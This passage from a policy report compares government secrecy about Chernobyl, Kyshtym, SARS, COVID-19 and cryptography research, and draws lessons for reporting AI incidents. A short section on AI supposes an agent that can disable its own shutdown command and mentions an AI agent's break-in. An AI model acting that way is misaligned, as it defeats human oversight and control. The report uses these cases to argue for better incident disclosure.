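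A House bill under consideration would give the Pentagon 30 days after completing that report to send it to the armed services committee, and the Senate's draft also sought to compel its release. The House deadline is weak because the Pentagon decides when the report is complete, and it was still calling the investigation unfinished months after the work was nearly done. A deadline counted from the date of the strike would be harder to avoid. Investigators who needed more time could publish interim findings, beginning with whether other units were still using the same software and old maps.

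## Soviet reactor secrecy and the Chernobyl accident

The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986 is probably the best-documented case in which secrecy may have helped cause an accident as well as hide one. Soviet reactor designers had known for more than two years that the reactor's emergency stop could briefly raise its power, but the operators who used it that night did not know this. Much of the evidence comes from *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually called INSAG-7, in which advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) revised their 1986 account. It reprints a 1991 report by a Soviet commission under Nikolai Shteynberg, which is harsher on the designers.

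### An emergency stop that could raise the power

A reactor runs on a chain reaction, in which neutrons split atoms, releasing more neutrons. Operators slow the reaction by lowering rods that absorb neutrons, and speed it up by raising them. Chernobyl's Unit 4, a Soviet RBMK reactor, had 211 of these rods, which moved through water-filled channels.

Water also absorbs some neutrons, so a channel full of water would have slowed the reaction even with its rod out. The designers therefore hung a length of graphite, which absorbs less than water, beneath most of the rods. When a rod was fully raised, its graphite sat in the middle of the seven-metre-high core with 1.25 metres of water above and below it. As the rod started down, the graphite pushed the water out of the bottom of the channel, and the reaction there sped up for a few seconds.

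The reactor's emergency stop could briefly increase the reaction if too few control rods were already partly inserted. According to calculations that the Soviet commission cites, the stop worked strongly with the equivalent of about 30 rods in the core, but with only seven it added to the reaction for the first eight seconds. A calculation made after the accident found that the core held the equivalent of eight rods just before the explosion.

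Steam absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so when the cooling water boiled, the reaction could speed up and boil still more water. An operator pressed the emergency button at 01:23:40. Alarms for rapidly rising power came on three seconds later, and six seconds after that the instruments indicated a burst fuel channel.

Experts have disagreed about what started the surge. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, describes one view that slowing pumps let the water boil and another that the falling rods came first. The IAEA advisers thought the rods were probably decisive, but said the exact trigger hardly mattered because the design had several weaknesses that could have destroyed the reactor.

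### Warnings from Leningrad and Ignalina

The first RBMK plant, near Leningrad, had an accident on 30 November 1975 that released radioactivity. The Ukrainian historians Sheretyuk and Karpukhina call it a precursor to Chernobyl. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect in a fuel channel, but a commission of the responsible ministry understood that the reactor's design was to blame, and in 1976 it called for urgent work on the emergency stop. Shteynberg's commission found that the ministry commission's recommendations had still not led to action by 1991, and that the people running the other RBMK plants never learned the real cause.

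Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the 1986 test at Chernobyl, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International about a rule introduced after the Leningrad accident. Operators needed the chief engineer's permission to run with the equivalent of fewer than 26 rods in the core, and had to shut down below 15. Staff at Chernobyl and elsewhere thought the rule was meant to keep the power even across the core, and did not know that the emergency stop also depended on it.

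The public may have known more about the leak than about its cause. Digges, writing for the environmental group Bellona, says that local people were told on radio and television to stay indoors, but that the details of the accident remain classified.

In May 1983, Samoylov (1983), a KGB officer in Moscow, reported that the Leningrad, Kursk and Chernobyl plants were the most dangerous because their reactors had no protective shell. Someone underlined the passage. According to Russian Life's *Chernobyl* (2016), state inspectors also warned that year that the reactor type was dangerous and would eventually have a serious accident.

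Engineers measured the rod effect in late 1983, during start-up tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania and at Chernobyl Unit 4, the reactor that later exploded. In December the Kurchatov Institute, the reactor's scientific supervisor, warned that an emergency stop at half power could increase the reaction, and that closer study would probably reveal other dangerous situations. Experts proposed redesigning the rods, and limiting how many could be fully raised at once until that was done. The design institute told all RBMK plants in 1984 that it intended to impose such a limit, but it never did. The IAEA advisers concluded that people had apparently forgotten the matter, and that many had believed the dangerous conditions would never arise.

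Forgotten Chernobyl, a website about the accident's history, lists the Chernobyl plant among the addressees of a 2 February 1984 letter about the effect. Somebody at the plant could therefore have read about the flaw two years before the explosion, although the control room's instructions did not include the warning. The historian Serhii Plokhy has called the information "top secret", according to *Chernobyl*, a Daily Express report on a television documentary. Secrecy would help explain why operators' training never included the warning, but complacency and neglect explain much of the failure to redesign the rods.

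### What the operators might have done with the warning

The test on 26 April was meant to find out whether a turbine that had lost its steam supply could power the cooling pumps while it slowed down. The plan required the reactor to run at no less than 700 megawatts of thermal power. Shortly before 12:30 a.m., the power unexpectedly fell to about 30 megawatts. The operators withdrew control rods to raise it, but reached only 200 megawatts and went ahead with the test anyway. They probably did not know how few rods remained in the core, because the control panel did not show the number and the computer took several minutes to calculate it.

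The Soviet commission believed that operators who understood the danger might have refused to take responsibility for preventing it manually. There is some evidence against this. The day before the accident, the operators kept the reactor running for hours at or below the 15-rod limit, apparently on purpose, and plants rewarded staff for meeting production targets. But breaking a rule that seems to be about spreading power evenly is very different from knowingly disabling the emergency stop. A supervisor who knew about the flaw would have had a strong reason to abandon the test when the power collapsed.

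The warning would have had to reach the operators well before the final minute. The commission thought that from about half past midnight, it may have been impossible to use the emergency stop without damaging the core. Operators would have needed training in how to avoid that state and how to get out of it by gentler means than the emergency stop. Knowledge of the flaw would probably have prevented the accident, though redesigned rods would have been a much more reliable protection.

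Secrecy also prevented people outside the Soviet nuclear industry from finding the flaw. At a meeting in Vienna in August 1986, Soviet experts presented data on the reactor and the position of its rods but did not mention the rod effect. Western analysts worked out the effect from the data, and Soviet experts acknowledged it at another conference in Vienna the following year. The analysts were trying to explain an accident, so they might not have looked as hard before it happened. Still, the IAEA advisers thought that a competent independent review would surely have found the design's defects.

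### Broken rules and a flawed design

At the 1986 meeting, the Soviet delegation blamed the accident almost entirely on the operators. The table compares its main accusations with what the IAEA advisers and the Soviet commission later found.

| Accusation in 1986 | Later finding on the rules | Effect on the accident |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the reactor below 700 megawatts | No rule forbade it | Made the reactor less stable |
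| Switched off emergency cooling | The IAEA advisers thought the chief engineer could authorise it; the commission considered it a breach | None |
| Blocked the automatic stop for the loss of both turbines | The rules allowed it at low power | Probably none, since the stop might have caused the same explosion earlier |
| Ran all eight main pumps | No rule forbade it, but some pumps exceeded their flow limit | Disputed |
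| Left too few rods in the core | A real breach | Large |

The operators therefore did break an important rule. The IAEA advisers also criticised them severely for changing the test on the spot when the reactor was in a very different state from the one planned. The advisers had objected that water was entering the core almost at boiling point, but Dyatlov replied in Nuclear Engineering International that the rules allowed this and that it happened whenever the power rose. He had gone to prison over the accident and had an obvious interest in defending his staff and himself, but the advisers had already withdrawn several of the original accusations.

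The best argument for putting the design ahead of the operators' breach is that a similar disaster could have happened without one. The Soviet commission described a reactor running at full power with 26 rods in the core, as the rules allowed. If an automatic system cut its power, according to the commission, the number of rods could fall below 15 within about an hour, and any attempt to shut down could then set off a similar explosion. In the other main type of Soviet reactor, the rules did not forbid fully raising the manual control rods. The operators' breach helps explain why the accident happened that night, but such a breach could destroy the reactor because of its design.

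The Soviet state learned from the accident while misleading others about it. Less than six weeks after the accident, it had plans to keep the control rods at least 1.2 metres inside the core and to double the minimum number of rods to 30. Two months later, in Vienna, it still blamed the plant's staff. A document in CIA files, apparently the Soviet account for the IAEA, describes nuclear power as having "a very good record of safety". The chairman of a later inquiry, apparently Shteynberg's, told Nuclear Engineering International that the reactor's designers and the Kurchatov Institute had refused to give him the data recorded during the accident.

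### The first three days

About 49,000 people lived in Pripyat, three kilometres from the plant. The explosion happened early on a Saturday, and children went to school that morning. Officials cut the town's long-distance telephone lines and told plant workers not to spread the news. A government commission arrived that evening, and buses began evacuating the town at two o'clock on Sunday afternoon, about 36 hours after the explosion.

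Officials had some reason to delay the evacuation, because radiation in the town was fairly low at first and people waiting outside for buses could have received a higher dose than people indoors. But that was also a good reason to tell residents to stay inside and close their windows, which would have required admitting the danger.

On Monday morning, contamination on a worker's shoes set off a radiation alarm at Sweden's Forsmark nuclear plant, about 1,100 kilometres from Chernobyl. The Swedes found that their own reactors were not leaking, and the wind and the mixture of radioactive substances pointed to a Soviet reactor. Soviet officials at first denied knowing of any accident. At 9 p.m. Moscow time, almost 68 hours after the explosion, a television newsreader announced in a few sentences that an accident had damaged a reactor at Chernobyl. The statement did not mention radiation or tell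 anyone what to do. Party leaders had discussed an announcement earlier that day, so Sweden may have hastened the admission without being its only cause.

Kyiv, about 100 kilometres south of the plant, held its May Day parade as usual. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, did not speak about the accident on television until 14 May.

### Harm from the explosion and harm from delay

Two workers died on the night of the explosion. Doctors confirmed acute radiation sickness in 134 plant and emergency workers, 28 of whom died within months. A prompt public announcement would have saved few if any of them, though accurate radiation readings at the plant might have kept some out of the most dangerous areas.

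Most of the harm from the delay came through milk. Cows ate grass contaminated with radioactive iodine, which collects in the thyroid gland and is especially dangerous to children. This iodine loses half its radioactivity every eight days. The Soviet health ministry set a limit for it in milk on 6 May, ten days after the explosion. A family drinking milk from a pasture contaminated on the first day would by then have taken in more than half the radioactive iodine it would have consumed without a limit. Poland, which detected the fallout itself, began giving out protective iodine on 29 April and reached more than 10 million children, though the fallout there was much lighter.

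The UN's scientific committee on radiation counted about 19,000 thyroid cancers between 1991 and 2015 among people who were under 18 at the time of the accident and lived in the affected parts of Ukraine, Belarus and Russia. It attributed about a quarter of them (4,800 cases) to the accident, with an uncertainty range of at least 7% to 50% (1,300 to 9,600 cases). Most patients survive this cancer. Nobody knows what share of these cases earlier warnings would have prevented, but if it were half, the delay would be responsible for about 2,400.

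The long-term deaths from other cancers are even less certain. A forum of UN agencies and the affected governments estimated in 2005 that radiation might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the roughly 600,000 people most exposed. Estimates for all of Europe reach the tens of thousands, but they depend heavily on how harmful very small doses are. Most of this harm comes from the explosion rather than the secrecy, because some of the contamination lasts for decades and announcing the accident could not have removed it.

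### Kyshtym and the silence of the CIA

Sweden had good reasons to publicise what it found, since it had to protect its own population and had no secret source to hide. A rival state's intelligence service may decide to keep its findings secret. On 29 September 1957 a tank of liquid radioactive waste exploded at the Mayak plutonium works, near Kyshtym in the Urals, after its cooling system failed. The authorities moved about 10,000 people from their homes over the next two years. The Soviet Union did not officially acknowledge the accident until 1989.

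The CIA had reports of a nuclear accident in the area within a few years but did not make them public. In 1976 Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biologist living in exile in Britain, described the disaster in a magazine article, and the head of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority dismissed the story as rubbish. The CIA released some of its files the following year, after a Freedom of Information Act request.

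The CIA knew something about one of the worst Soviet nuclear accidents for well over a decade without exposing it. Critics suspected that the agency had kept quiet to protect the young American nuclear industry. That is possible, but no released document is known to prove it, and the CIA also had to protect its sources and could not be sure what had happened. Whatever its motive, the agency withheld information that mattered to American engineers, who stored similar waste in tanks and would have wanted to know that one could explode.

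### The Convention on Early Notification

Governments adopted a treaty on reporting nuclear accidents exactly five months after Chernobyl. It came into force on 27 October 1986, according to the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). The full text is in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986).

The treaty requires a country to "forthwith notify" the IAEA and any state that an accident may physically affect, and to give the accident's time, place and nature. The country must then promptly provide what it knows about the likely cause, the radioactive release and the weather, along with any measures to protect people. The treaty covers reactors, fuel and waste facilities, and the transport of nuclear materials, among other things.

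The duty to report an accident applies only if radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border in a way that could matter for another country's safety. Reporting other accidents is voluntary. The treaty requires reporting "forthwith" but sets no deadline in hours, and the country where the accident happened makes the first judgement about whether it is serious enough to report. The treaty does not require a government to inform its own public, and a government can ask others to keep some of the details confidential. Disputes between countries can go to arbitration or court, but a country can opt out of both when it joins.

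The treaty would have required the Soviet Union to report the Chernobyl explosion, but not the measurements at Ignalina, which involved no release of radioactive material. It might not have covered the Kyshtym accident either, since most of the fallout landed inside the Soviet Union. The treaty therefore helps other countries protect themselves during an accident, but does much less to help them learn from a near miss. The Convention on Nuclear Safety of 1994 partly fills this gap by requiring countries to report regularly on the safety of their civil nuclear power plants.

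The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, adopted in 1986 after Chernobyl, has a mixed record. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, but no country admitted to a release. Scientists later traced it to the southern Urals and named Mayak, the site of the 1957 explosion, as the likely source. Russia denied that Mayak was responsible. The amounts reaching Europe were too small to threaten health, so Russia may have had no duty to report the release under the convention even if the scientists were right.

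Openness within Russia has also varied. Officials announced a March 1992 reactor leak at the Leningrad plant within about a day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Radioactivity Leaked by Russian Nuclear Plant* (1992). In March 1998, a cooling system leak forced another reactor there to shut down. Kudrik (1998) reports that the plant took a week to disclose this, in a local newspaper, though radiation levels were reportedly normal.

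### What carries over to AI

Chernobyl's operators had a safety limit but did not know the reason for it. The same could happen with AI. Suppose a government finds that an agent can disable its own shutdown command when it has access to a certain kind of software. It tells companies to restrict that access but classifies the reason. A company in a hurry may treat the restriction as a formality and make an exception, while its engineers still expect the shutdown command to protect them. The government could warn companies that the agent might disable the command without publishing a method for making this happen.

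The way Chernobyl became public applies less well to AI. Fallout crosses borders whether or not a government admits to an accident, and its composition helps scientists identify the source. A break-in by an AI agent may leave no comparable evidence, as in the Hugging Face case, and many AI failures never leave the laboratory. A treaty on AI incidents modelled on the nuclear one would lack the independent check that fallout provides.

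Some AI models are easier for outsiders to examine than a Soviet reactor was. Researchers anywhere can test a model that its developer has released for download, and may find a flaw that the developer's government would prefer to hide. They cannot test a model that a company or ministry uses only internally.

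## SARS in 2003 and COVID-19 in 2020

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a pneumonia caused by a new coronavirus, broke out in southern China in November 2002, and officials hid its extent for five months. The government then sacked officials, tightened its reporting rules and invested in disease control. The outbreak of a related virus in Wuhan 17 years later tested whether those reforms had stopped the concealment. China's 2025 rules on cyber incidents are based on much the same idea as the SARS reforms, that faster reporting to the central government will stop local officials from hiding bad news.

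### The months of silence

The first known SARS patient fell ill in Guangdong province in mid-November 2002. By late January, experts from the province and the health ministry had written a report on the disease, according to a paper in the Institute of Medicine's *Learning from SARS* (2004). The report was marked "top secret", so only the most senior provincial health officials could open it, and for three days none of them was available. The province then sent hospitals a bulletin, but most health workers were away for the Chinese New Year.

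Under China's rules on state secrets, an infectious disease was secret until the health ministry announced it, and a doctor or journalist who spoke earlier risked punishment for leaking. Text messages about a "deadly flu" spread through Guangzhou, the provincial capital, on 8 February. Three days later, officials held press conferences, reported 305 cases and played down the danger. On 23 February the provincial propaganda bureau stopped the coverage again, and the blackout lasted through the March session of the National People's Congress, China's legislature.

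Because the report was secret, Guangdong's health officials could not discuss the disease with other provinces, and Hong Kong was not warned. When a SARS patient reached a military hospital in Beijing on 2 March, the doctors there knew little about the disease. This is consistent with the idea that hiding failures makes later ones worse, since Beijing's hospitals could not learn from Guangdong's experience. But sharing the report might not have helped much, because it did not say that the disease was highly contagious or call for strict precautions. By the end of February, nearly half of Guangzhou's 900 cases were health workers.

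### Jiang Yanyong's letter

On 3 April the health minister, Zhang Wenkang, told reporters that Beijing had 12 SARS cases, three of them fatal. Jiang Yanyong, a 71-year-old surgeon at a Beijing military hospital, knew from colleagues that this was false. He wrote to two television stations, but neither followed up. On 8 April TIME (2003) published his signed statement that another military hospital had 60 SARS patients and that seven had died. Jiang added that officials had told hospital leaders about the disease in March but had forbidden them to publicise it during the legislature's session.

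The World Health Organization (WHO) raised Jiang's allegations with Chinese leaders, and other doctors confirmed them anonymously. On 20 April the government increased its count of cases in Beijing from 37 to 339 and removed the health minister and the city's mayor.

Jiang may have hastened this change of policy more than he caused it. In *China's Response to SARS*, Fewsmith cites a report that on 7 April Premier Wen Jiabao was already talking about the military's failure to report its cases. The army ran 16 of Beijing's 175 hospitals and withheld their figures from the health ministry until mid-April. Party leaders were partly victims of the secrecy they demanded, because city officials also hid the extent of the outbreak from them.

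At least 120 officials had lost their posts by 8 May. Emergency regulations issued that month assigned responsibilities for health crises and provided for a joint office that included the military. Concealing an epidemic had been illegal since 1989, so the sackings were probably a bigger change than the new rules. The government also built an online system for hospitals to report cases directly to the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national disease agency.

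Chinese authorities continued to restrict public discussion of the cover-up. In July 2003, the Propaganda Department told at least one television station not to invite academics to discuss the government's handling of SARS, according to the Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Freedom of the Press and the 2002-2003 SARS Outbreak*. The state kept Jiang under surveillance until he died in 2023, according to Feng's *Doctor who exposed the size of the 2003 SARS outbreak dies at 91* (2023).

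### Three weeks in Wuhan

On 24 December 2019 doctors at Wuhan Central Hospital sent fluid from a patient's lungs to a genomics company. By 27 December the company had sequenced most of a new coronavirus similar to the SARS virus, according to *How Early Signs of a SARS-Like Virus Were Spotted, Spread, and Throttled* (2020), an investigation by the Chinese business magazine Caixin. The company telephoned the doctors instead of sending its results. The table combines Caixin's account with internal documents that the Associated Press obtained and that appear in Kang (2021), in *China Confronts COVID-19*.

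| Date | Inside the government and laboratories | In public |
|---|---|---|
| 30–31 December | Wuhan officials warn hospitals in internal notices | The notices leak; the city announces cases of viral pneumonia |
| 1–3 January | A government laboratory sequences the whole virus; health officials restrict samples and publication | National television reports that eight doctors have been punished for spreading rumours |
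| 5–6 January | A Shanghai laboratory warns that the virus probably spreads through the airways; the CDC secretly raises its emergency level | The WHO, relying on Chinese information, reports no evidence of significant spread between people |
| 9 January | WHO officials are still asking for data on patients | China announces a new coronavirus |
| 14–15 January | The national health chief tells provinces to prepare for a pandemic | A senior CDC official says the risk of sustained spread between people is low |
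| 20 January | | A leading government expert confirms that the virus spreads between people |

On 30 December Li Wenliang, a 34-year-old eye doctor at Wuhan Central Hospital, told fellow doctors in a private chat group that his hospital had seven patients with a SARS-like illness, and advised them to protect themselves and their families. His messages spread widely online. Hospital officials questioned him the next day. On 3 January police made him sign a reprimand that described sharing the information as "illegal", according to China Media Project's *Reclaiming Doctor Li* (2020). He later caught the virus from a patient and died on 7 February.

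A test result that the doctors shared wrongly identified the virus as SARS, when it was a close relative. But the precautions Li recommended were right for either virus, so censors who allowed only fully accurate warnings would have removed this useful one. More than 230 of the hospital's 4,000 medical staff caught COVID-19, the highest rate of any hospital in Wuhan. Caixin's *Reprimand of Whistleblower Doctor 'Inappropriate,' Investigator Says* (2020) attributes this partly to officials' control of information.

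On the day Li signed his reprimand, China's National Health Commission issued a confidential order requiring laboratories across the country to send any samples to designated institutions or destroy them, and to publish nothing about the virus without permission. U.S. Right to Know's *Beijing ordered destruction of early coronavirus samples, secret memo shows* quotes the order, in machine translation, as saying that "no institution or individual" could release information without authorisation. U.S. Right to Know is a campaign group, but Caixin and the Associated Press had also seen the document.

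The commission said it was protecting laboratory safety. That was a serious reason to restrict samples, since the SARS virus escaped from a Beijing laboratory in 2004 and infected several people. But it didn't justify a ban on publishing, because a genetic sequence on a website cannot infect anyone. Under the test of justified confidentiality, the commission could have restricted the samples and still announced that a contagious relative of SARS was spreading.

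### The genome and Zhang Yongzhen's laboratory

By 5 January three government laboratories had separately sequenced the virus's full genome, which other countries needed to develop tests, but none published it at first. Zhang Yongzhen, a virologist in Shanghai, also had the sequence by 5 January and warned the National Health Commission about the virus. His group put the sequence online on 11 January, and the government laboratories published theirs the next day.

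Zhang's decision to publish may have helped alert his own government. By 9 January, scientists in Bangkok had a partial sequence from a sick traveller but nothing to compare it with. When Zhang's sequence appeared, it matched theirs completely, and Thailand told the WHO, which announced the case on 13 January. The next day China's health chief, Ma Xiaowei, told provincial officials that the Thai case had changed the situation significantly, and ordered them to prepare for a pandemic. Earlier publication would have brought this match forward by only about two days, but it would have given test developers about an extra week.

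Accounts differ on when officials closed Zhang's laboratory. According to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese laboratory that first shared coronavirus genome with world ordered to close*, they ordered it to shut for "rectification" on 12 January, the day after he published, without giving a specific reason. But the Associated Press's *Toxic*, a later investigation, dates the order to 6 January. If the earlier date is right, the closure cannot have been a punishment for publishing, though it might have been a response to his warning. Safety rules could also explain it, because the laboratory had passed its annual inspection on 5 January but did not receive the credentials to work on this virus until 24 January. Whatever the motive, the closure interrupted the work of a group that had just sequenced the virus within days.

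Some scientists consider the release of the genome reasonably fast, and it was much faster than for SARS.

| | SARS | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| First known illness | November 2002 | December 2019 |
| First official announcement | 10 February 2003 | 31 December 2019 |
| Genome published | April 2003 | 11 January 2020 |
| Government admits the main danger | 20 April 2003 | 20 January 2020 |

Part of the improvement came from better sequencing machines, but Chinese laboratories also deserve credit for using them well. There was also a case for checking the result, because in February 2003 the CDC's chief virologist had examined just two samples and wrongly announced that SARS was caused by chlamydia, a bacterium. Peter Daszak, whose New York research organisation had worked with the Wuhan Institute of Virology, told the Associated Press that it was worse to tell the public something wrong.

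The need to check the genome explains a delay of a few days better than the full delay. By 7 January a university team in Wuhan had obtained a sequence that matched one from a government laboratory, but the authorities still released nothing. Kang reports that some CDC researchers wanted to publish first and take the credit. The genome's quick release also didn't give the WHO the patient data it needed to judge how easily the virus spread, and people deciding whether to travel or hold a banquet needed that information more than the genome.

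### Who hid what from whom

Local officials can hide an outbreak from the central government, and the central government can hide it from the public. The reforms after SARS dealt mainly with local concealment. Both kinds of concealment occurred in 2020, and some of the evidence is consistent with either.

The clearest evidence of local concealment is the reprimand that a Wuhan police station issued to Li. According to Chinese press reports, officials in Wuhan also obstructed doctors who tried to report cases and told staff to go through their supervisors first. A genomics company employee told Caixin that an official from Hubei, the province that includes Wuhan, phoned on 1 January with an order to stop testing and destroy samples. This account comes from one anonymous source, so it is weaker evidence than the written national order two days later.

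Central control is better documented. The order of 3 January came from Beijing, and so did a memo recording Ma's teleconference of 14 January. The memo said that clusters of cases suggested the virus could spread between people. Soon afterwards the National Health Commission sent provinces 63 pages of instructions, marked "not to be publicly disclosed", on finding patients and protecting hospital staff. The government therefore acted on the danger for six days before telling the public. The Associated Press estimated that more than 3,000 people became infected in that time.

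The CDC's internal bulletins listed no new cases reported by local officials between 5 and 17 January, although hundreds of patients were appearing in hospitals. Wuhan's officials may not have reported them, or the CDC may not have recorded them. In Shenzhen, far from Wuhan, the microbiologist Yuen Kwok-yung confirmed six cases in one family on 12 January and said he had told the CDC "of all levels". Those cases did not appear in the bulletins either, which suggests that Wuhan's officials were not the only problem.

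The official inquiry into Li's treatment blamed only local officials. In March 2020 a national disciplinary body called the reprimand inappropriate, and the Wuhan police withdrew it, apologised to his family and punished two officers. But national television had broadcast the punishment of the eight doctors. Wuhan's mayor, Zhou Xianwang, said he could disclose information only with authorisation. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the law had restricted provincial governments in the same way in 2003.

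Central control made local concealment easier. If laboratories had been free to publish their results, or doctors to warn colleagues openly, they might have informed Beijing as well as the public when Wuhan's officials did not. An online reporting system is a poor substitute if officials can discourage doctors from using it. Sacking officials after SARS may also have had the perverse effect of encouraging concealment. Ray Yip, a former head of the US disease agency's office in China, suggested that Wuhan's officials remembered the sackings and were trying to save themselves.

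The restrictions continued after the virus was known everywhere. Before scientists took samples at the Wuhan market where many early patients worked, officials had it disinfected, which destroyed evidence about where the virus came from. The Associated Press reported that a leaked propaganda directive from early 2020 prohibited media from covering the virus's origins without permission, and that Chinese scientists were later barred from some foreign conferences. After SARS, Chinese and foreign scientists had worked together to trace that virus to bats. Research into origins has therefore suffered most since 2020, although it is the kind most likely to help prevent another outbreak.

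### What earlier action might have prevented

In a 2020 *Nature* study, Shengjie Lai and colleagues estimated how many cases China could have avoided by acting sooner. They simulated the virus's spread within and between about 340 Chinese cities, using mobile phone location data to represent travel. They estimated that mainland China had about 114,000 cases by 29 February, then reran the model with earlier control measures. Wuhan's lockdown began on 23 January, so readers can compare each hypothetical date with what officials knew by then.

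| Start of measures | Estimated reduction in cases | Cases remaining | What officials knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week earlier (about 16 January) | 66% | 39,000 | Ma had just told provinces to prepare for a pandemic |
| Two weeks earlier (about 9 January) | 86% | 16,000 | The virus was new, related to SARS and probably contagious |
| Three weeks earlier (about 2 January) | 95% | 6,000 | A few dozen people had an unexplained pneumonia |

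The model assumes that the package of measures would have worked just as well if it had begun earlier. These measures included limits on travel, less contact between people, and the rapid detection and isolation of patients, which was more effective in the model than the other two. But rapid detection depends on tests, and on 2 January there were none for this virus. People might also have been less willing to stay at home when they knew of only a few dozen cases. The one-week estimate is the most realistic, but it too is uncertain, since the middle half of the model's results ranged from 50% to 82%. All the estimates are for mainland China only, so they don't directly measure the effect on the pandemic elsewhere.

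The model also concerns earlier action rather than earlier publication. A government can publish a warning without acting on it, and others can ignore it. The United States had nearly two months to prepare after China's public warning of 20 January, and used them badly. China began preparing its hospitals before it told the public. Yip thought this was right and called waiting until 20 January "not an unreasonable delay". Benjamin Cowling, an epidemiologist in Hong Kong, pointed out that officials who raise a false alarm may find it harder to mobilise people later.

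Publication could still have prevented some infections without a lockdown. Wuhan held a banquet for tens of thousands of people during the six days of silence, and some of them would probably have stayed away if they had read Ma's memo. Doctors could have worn better protection from the start of January. Nobody has a good estimate of how many cases these precautions would have prevented, and it would be wrong to use the model's 66% as one.

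### The International Health Regulations

In 2003 China had no treaty duty to report SARS, because the International Health Regulations then required countries to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. WHO's revised *International Health Regulations* (2005), which took effect in 2007, require a country to assess unusual health events with a standard set of questions, such as whether the event is serious and whether it could spread abroad. Within 24 hours of that assessment, the country must notify WHO of anything that may be an international emergency, even if nobody has yet identified the disease.

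The new regulations also let the WHO use unofficial sources, such as news stories and reports from doctors. The WHO must ask the country to verify the information, and the country must send at least an initial reply within 24 hours. A government that says nothing can therefore no longer keep the WHO from looking into an outbreak.

This part of the system worked in 2020. According to Channels TV's *Ten key moments in WHO's Covid-19 response* (2021), WHO staff found the notice on the Wuhan health commission's website on 31 December, along with a report on ProMED, an outbreak-alert service. Caixin wrote instead that China notified the WHO that day. The WHO asked for more information on 1 January, and China replied two days later that there were 44 cases and no deaths.

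The regulations were much less effective at getting the details. After its first notice, a country must keep sending information, but it has to include details such as laboratory results only "where possible". In recordings of internal meetings that the Associated Press obtained, the WHO's emergencies chief, Michael Ryan, complained that China was providing the minimum the law required and that the organisation could do little about it. The WHO cannot enter a country without permission or penalise one that withholds data.

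The WHO was also reluctant to use its influence. Its officials praised China publicly while complaining privately, apparently in the hope of getting more data. The WHO could have complained publicly, as it did in September 2019 when it rebuked Tanzania for withholding details of a suspected Ebola outbreak, but some experts thought that China might then have provided no data at all. An independent panel later called the international alert system "too slow—and too meek", according to Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic*. The panel also said that China's local and national authorities could have acted more forcefully in January, and criticised other countries for reacting slowly.

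Another weakness of the 24-hour deadline is that it starts only when the country completes its own assessment, so a government can delay the deadline by delaying the assessment. The nuclear accident convention adopted after Chernobyl likewise leaves the first judgement to the country where the accident happened. In negotiations on amending the health regulations, several countries, including Russia, India and the United States, proposed a 48-hour limit for completing the assessment (WHO, 2023).

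Governments adopted amendments in 2024 without that limit. The amendments created a higher level of alert, called a "pandemic emergency", and new arrangements for funding and for overseeing how countries apply the rules. They took effect for most countries in September 2025. The United States, which had supported a 48-hour limit, rejected the amendments in July 2025.

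## Research withheld because it is dangerous

In most of the cases described so far, governments hid warnings that people could have used to protect themselves. Governments also withhold information that could help someone do harm, such as the design of a weapon. The risk of such harm is the best argument for state secrecy about AI, and officials made the same argument earlier in disputes over cryptography, hydrogen bombs and bird flu.

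### The case for secrecy

*Information Hazards*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), classifies the risks of spreading true information. Specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus, can be hazardous, but a general idea or proof that something is possible can be enough for a skilled attacker. Even when the facts are already public, an expert who singles out the most dangerous ones saves an attacker a long search, so pointing out that something is already on the internet does not fully answer the concern.

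Publication also can't be undone, so if officials are unsure how dangerous a finding is, they have reason to withhold it at first and decide later whether to release it.

Another argument for letting the state decide, rather than each scientist, is that the risk of a mistaken publication grows with the number of people deciding. Suppose 20 laboratories independently make the same dangerous discovery, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. The chance that at least one of them publishes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the "unilateralist's curse" in a later paper. A government that can bind all 20 laboratories avoids it, and may also know from its spies what hostile groups still lack. But if 20 laboratories can make the discovery, a hostile one probably can too, and a single mistake by an official with power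 over all of them can suppress a useful finding everywhere.

Bostrom writes that the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing, that ignorance is often more dangerous than knowledge, and that policies restricting information have often served special interests. He does not conclude that governments should censor more. An enemy can also learn which ideas are valuable from clumsy attempts to suppress them. Bostrom's paper doesn't try to measure how common or serious these hazards are, so it leaves open how well officials have judged them in practice.

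### Cryptography papers and the National Security Agency

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets people who have never met exchange secret messages. Until then the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had a near-monopoly on cryptography research. In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, warned the main professional body for electrical engineers that discussing such work at an international conference might break arms-export law. The NSA said he had acted on his own. That October Hellman presented two of his students' papers himself on the advice of Stanford's lawyers, because the students had more to lose from a long court case.

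In 1978, the government imposed secrecy orders on two patent applications, one for a cipher device by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, and one for a voice scrambler. Such orders forbid inventors to disclose their own inventions. After protests, officials withdrew both orders within about six months.

The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then tried persuasion. In 1981 a study group of academics and officials recommended that authors voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, and an advisory committee could hear disputes, but nobody could force an author to comply. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Some researchers took part, and the NSA objected to few papers. In 1989 the agency persuaded Xerox not to publish a paper by Ralph Merkle, a former student of Hellman's, but a copy soon appeared on the internet.

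Open research on cryptography has greatly improved security. Public-key methods now protect online payments, private messages and software updates. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, had found the main methods by 1974, but the agency kept them secret until 1997 and apparently made little use of them. If American researchers hadn't rediscovered them, the public might have waited decades for them.

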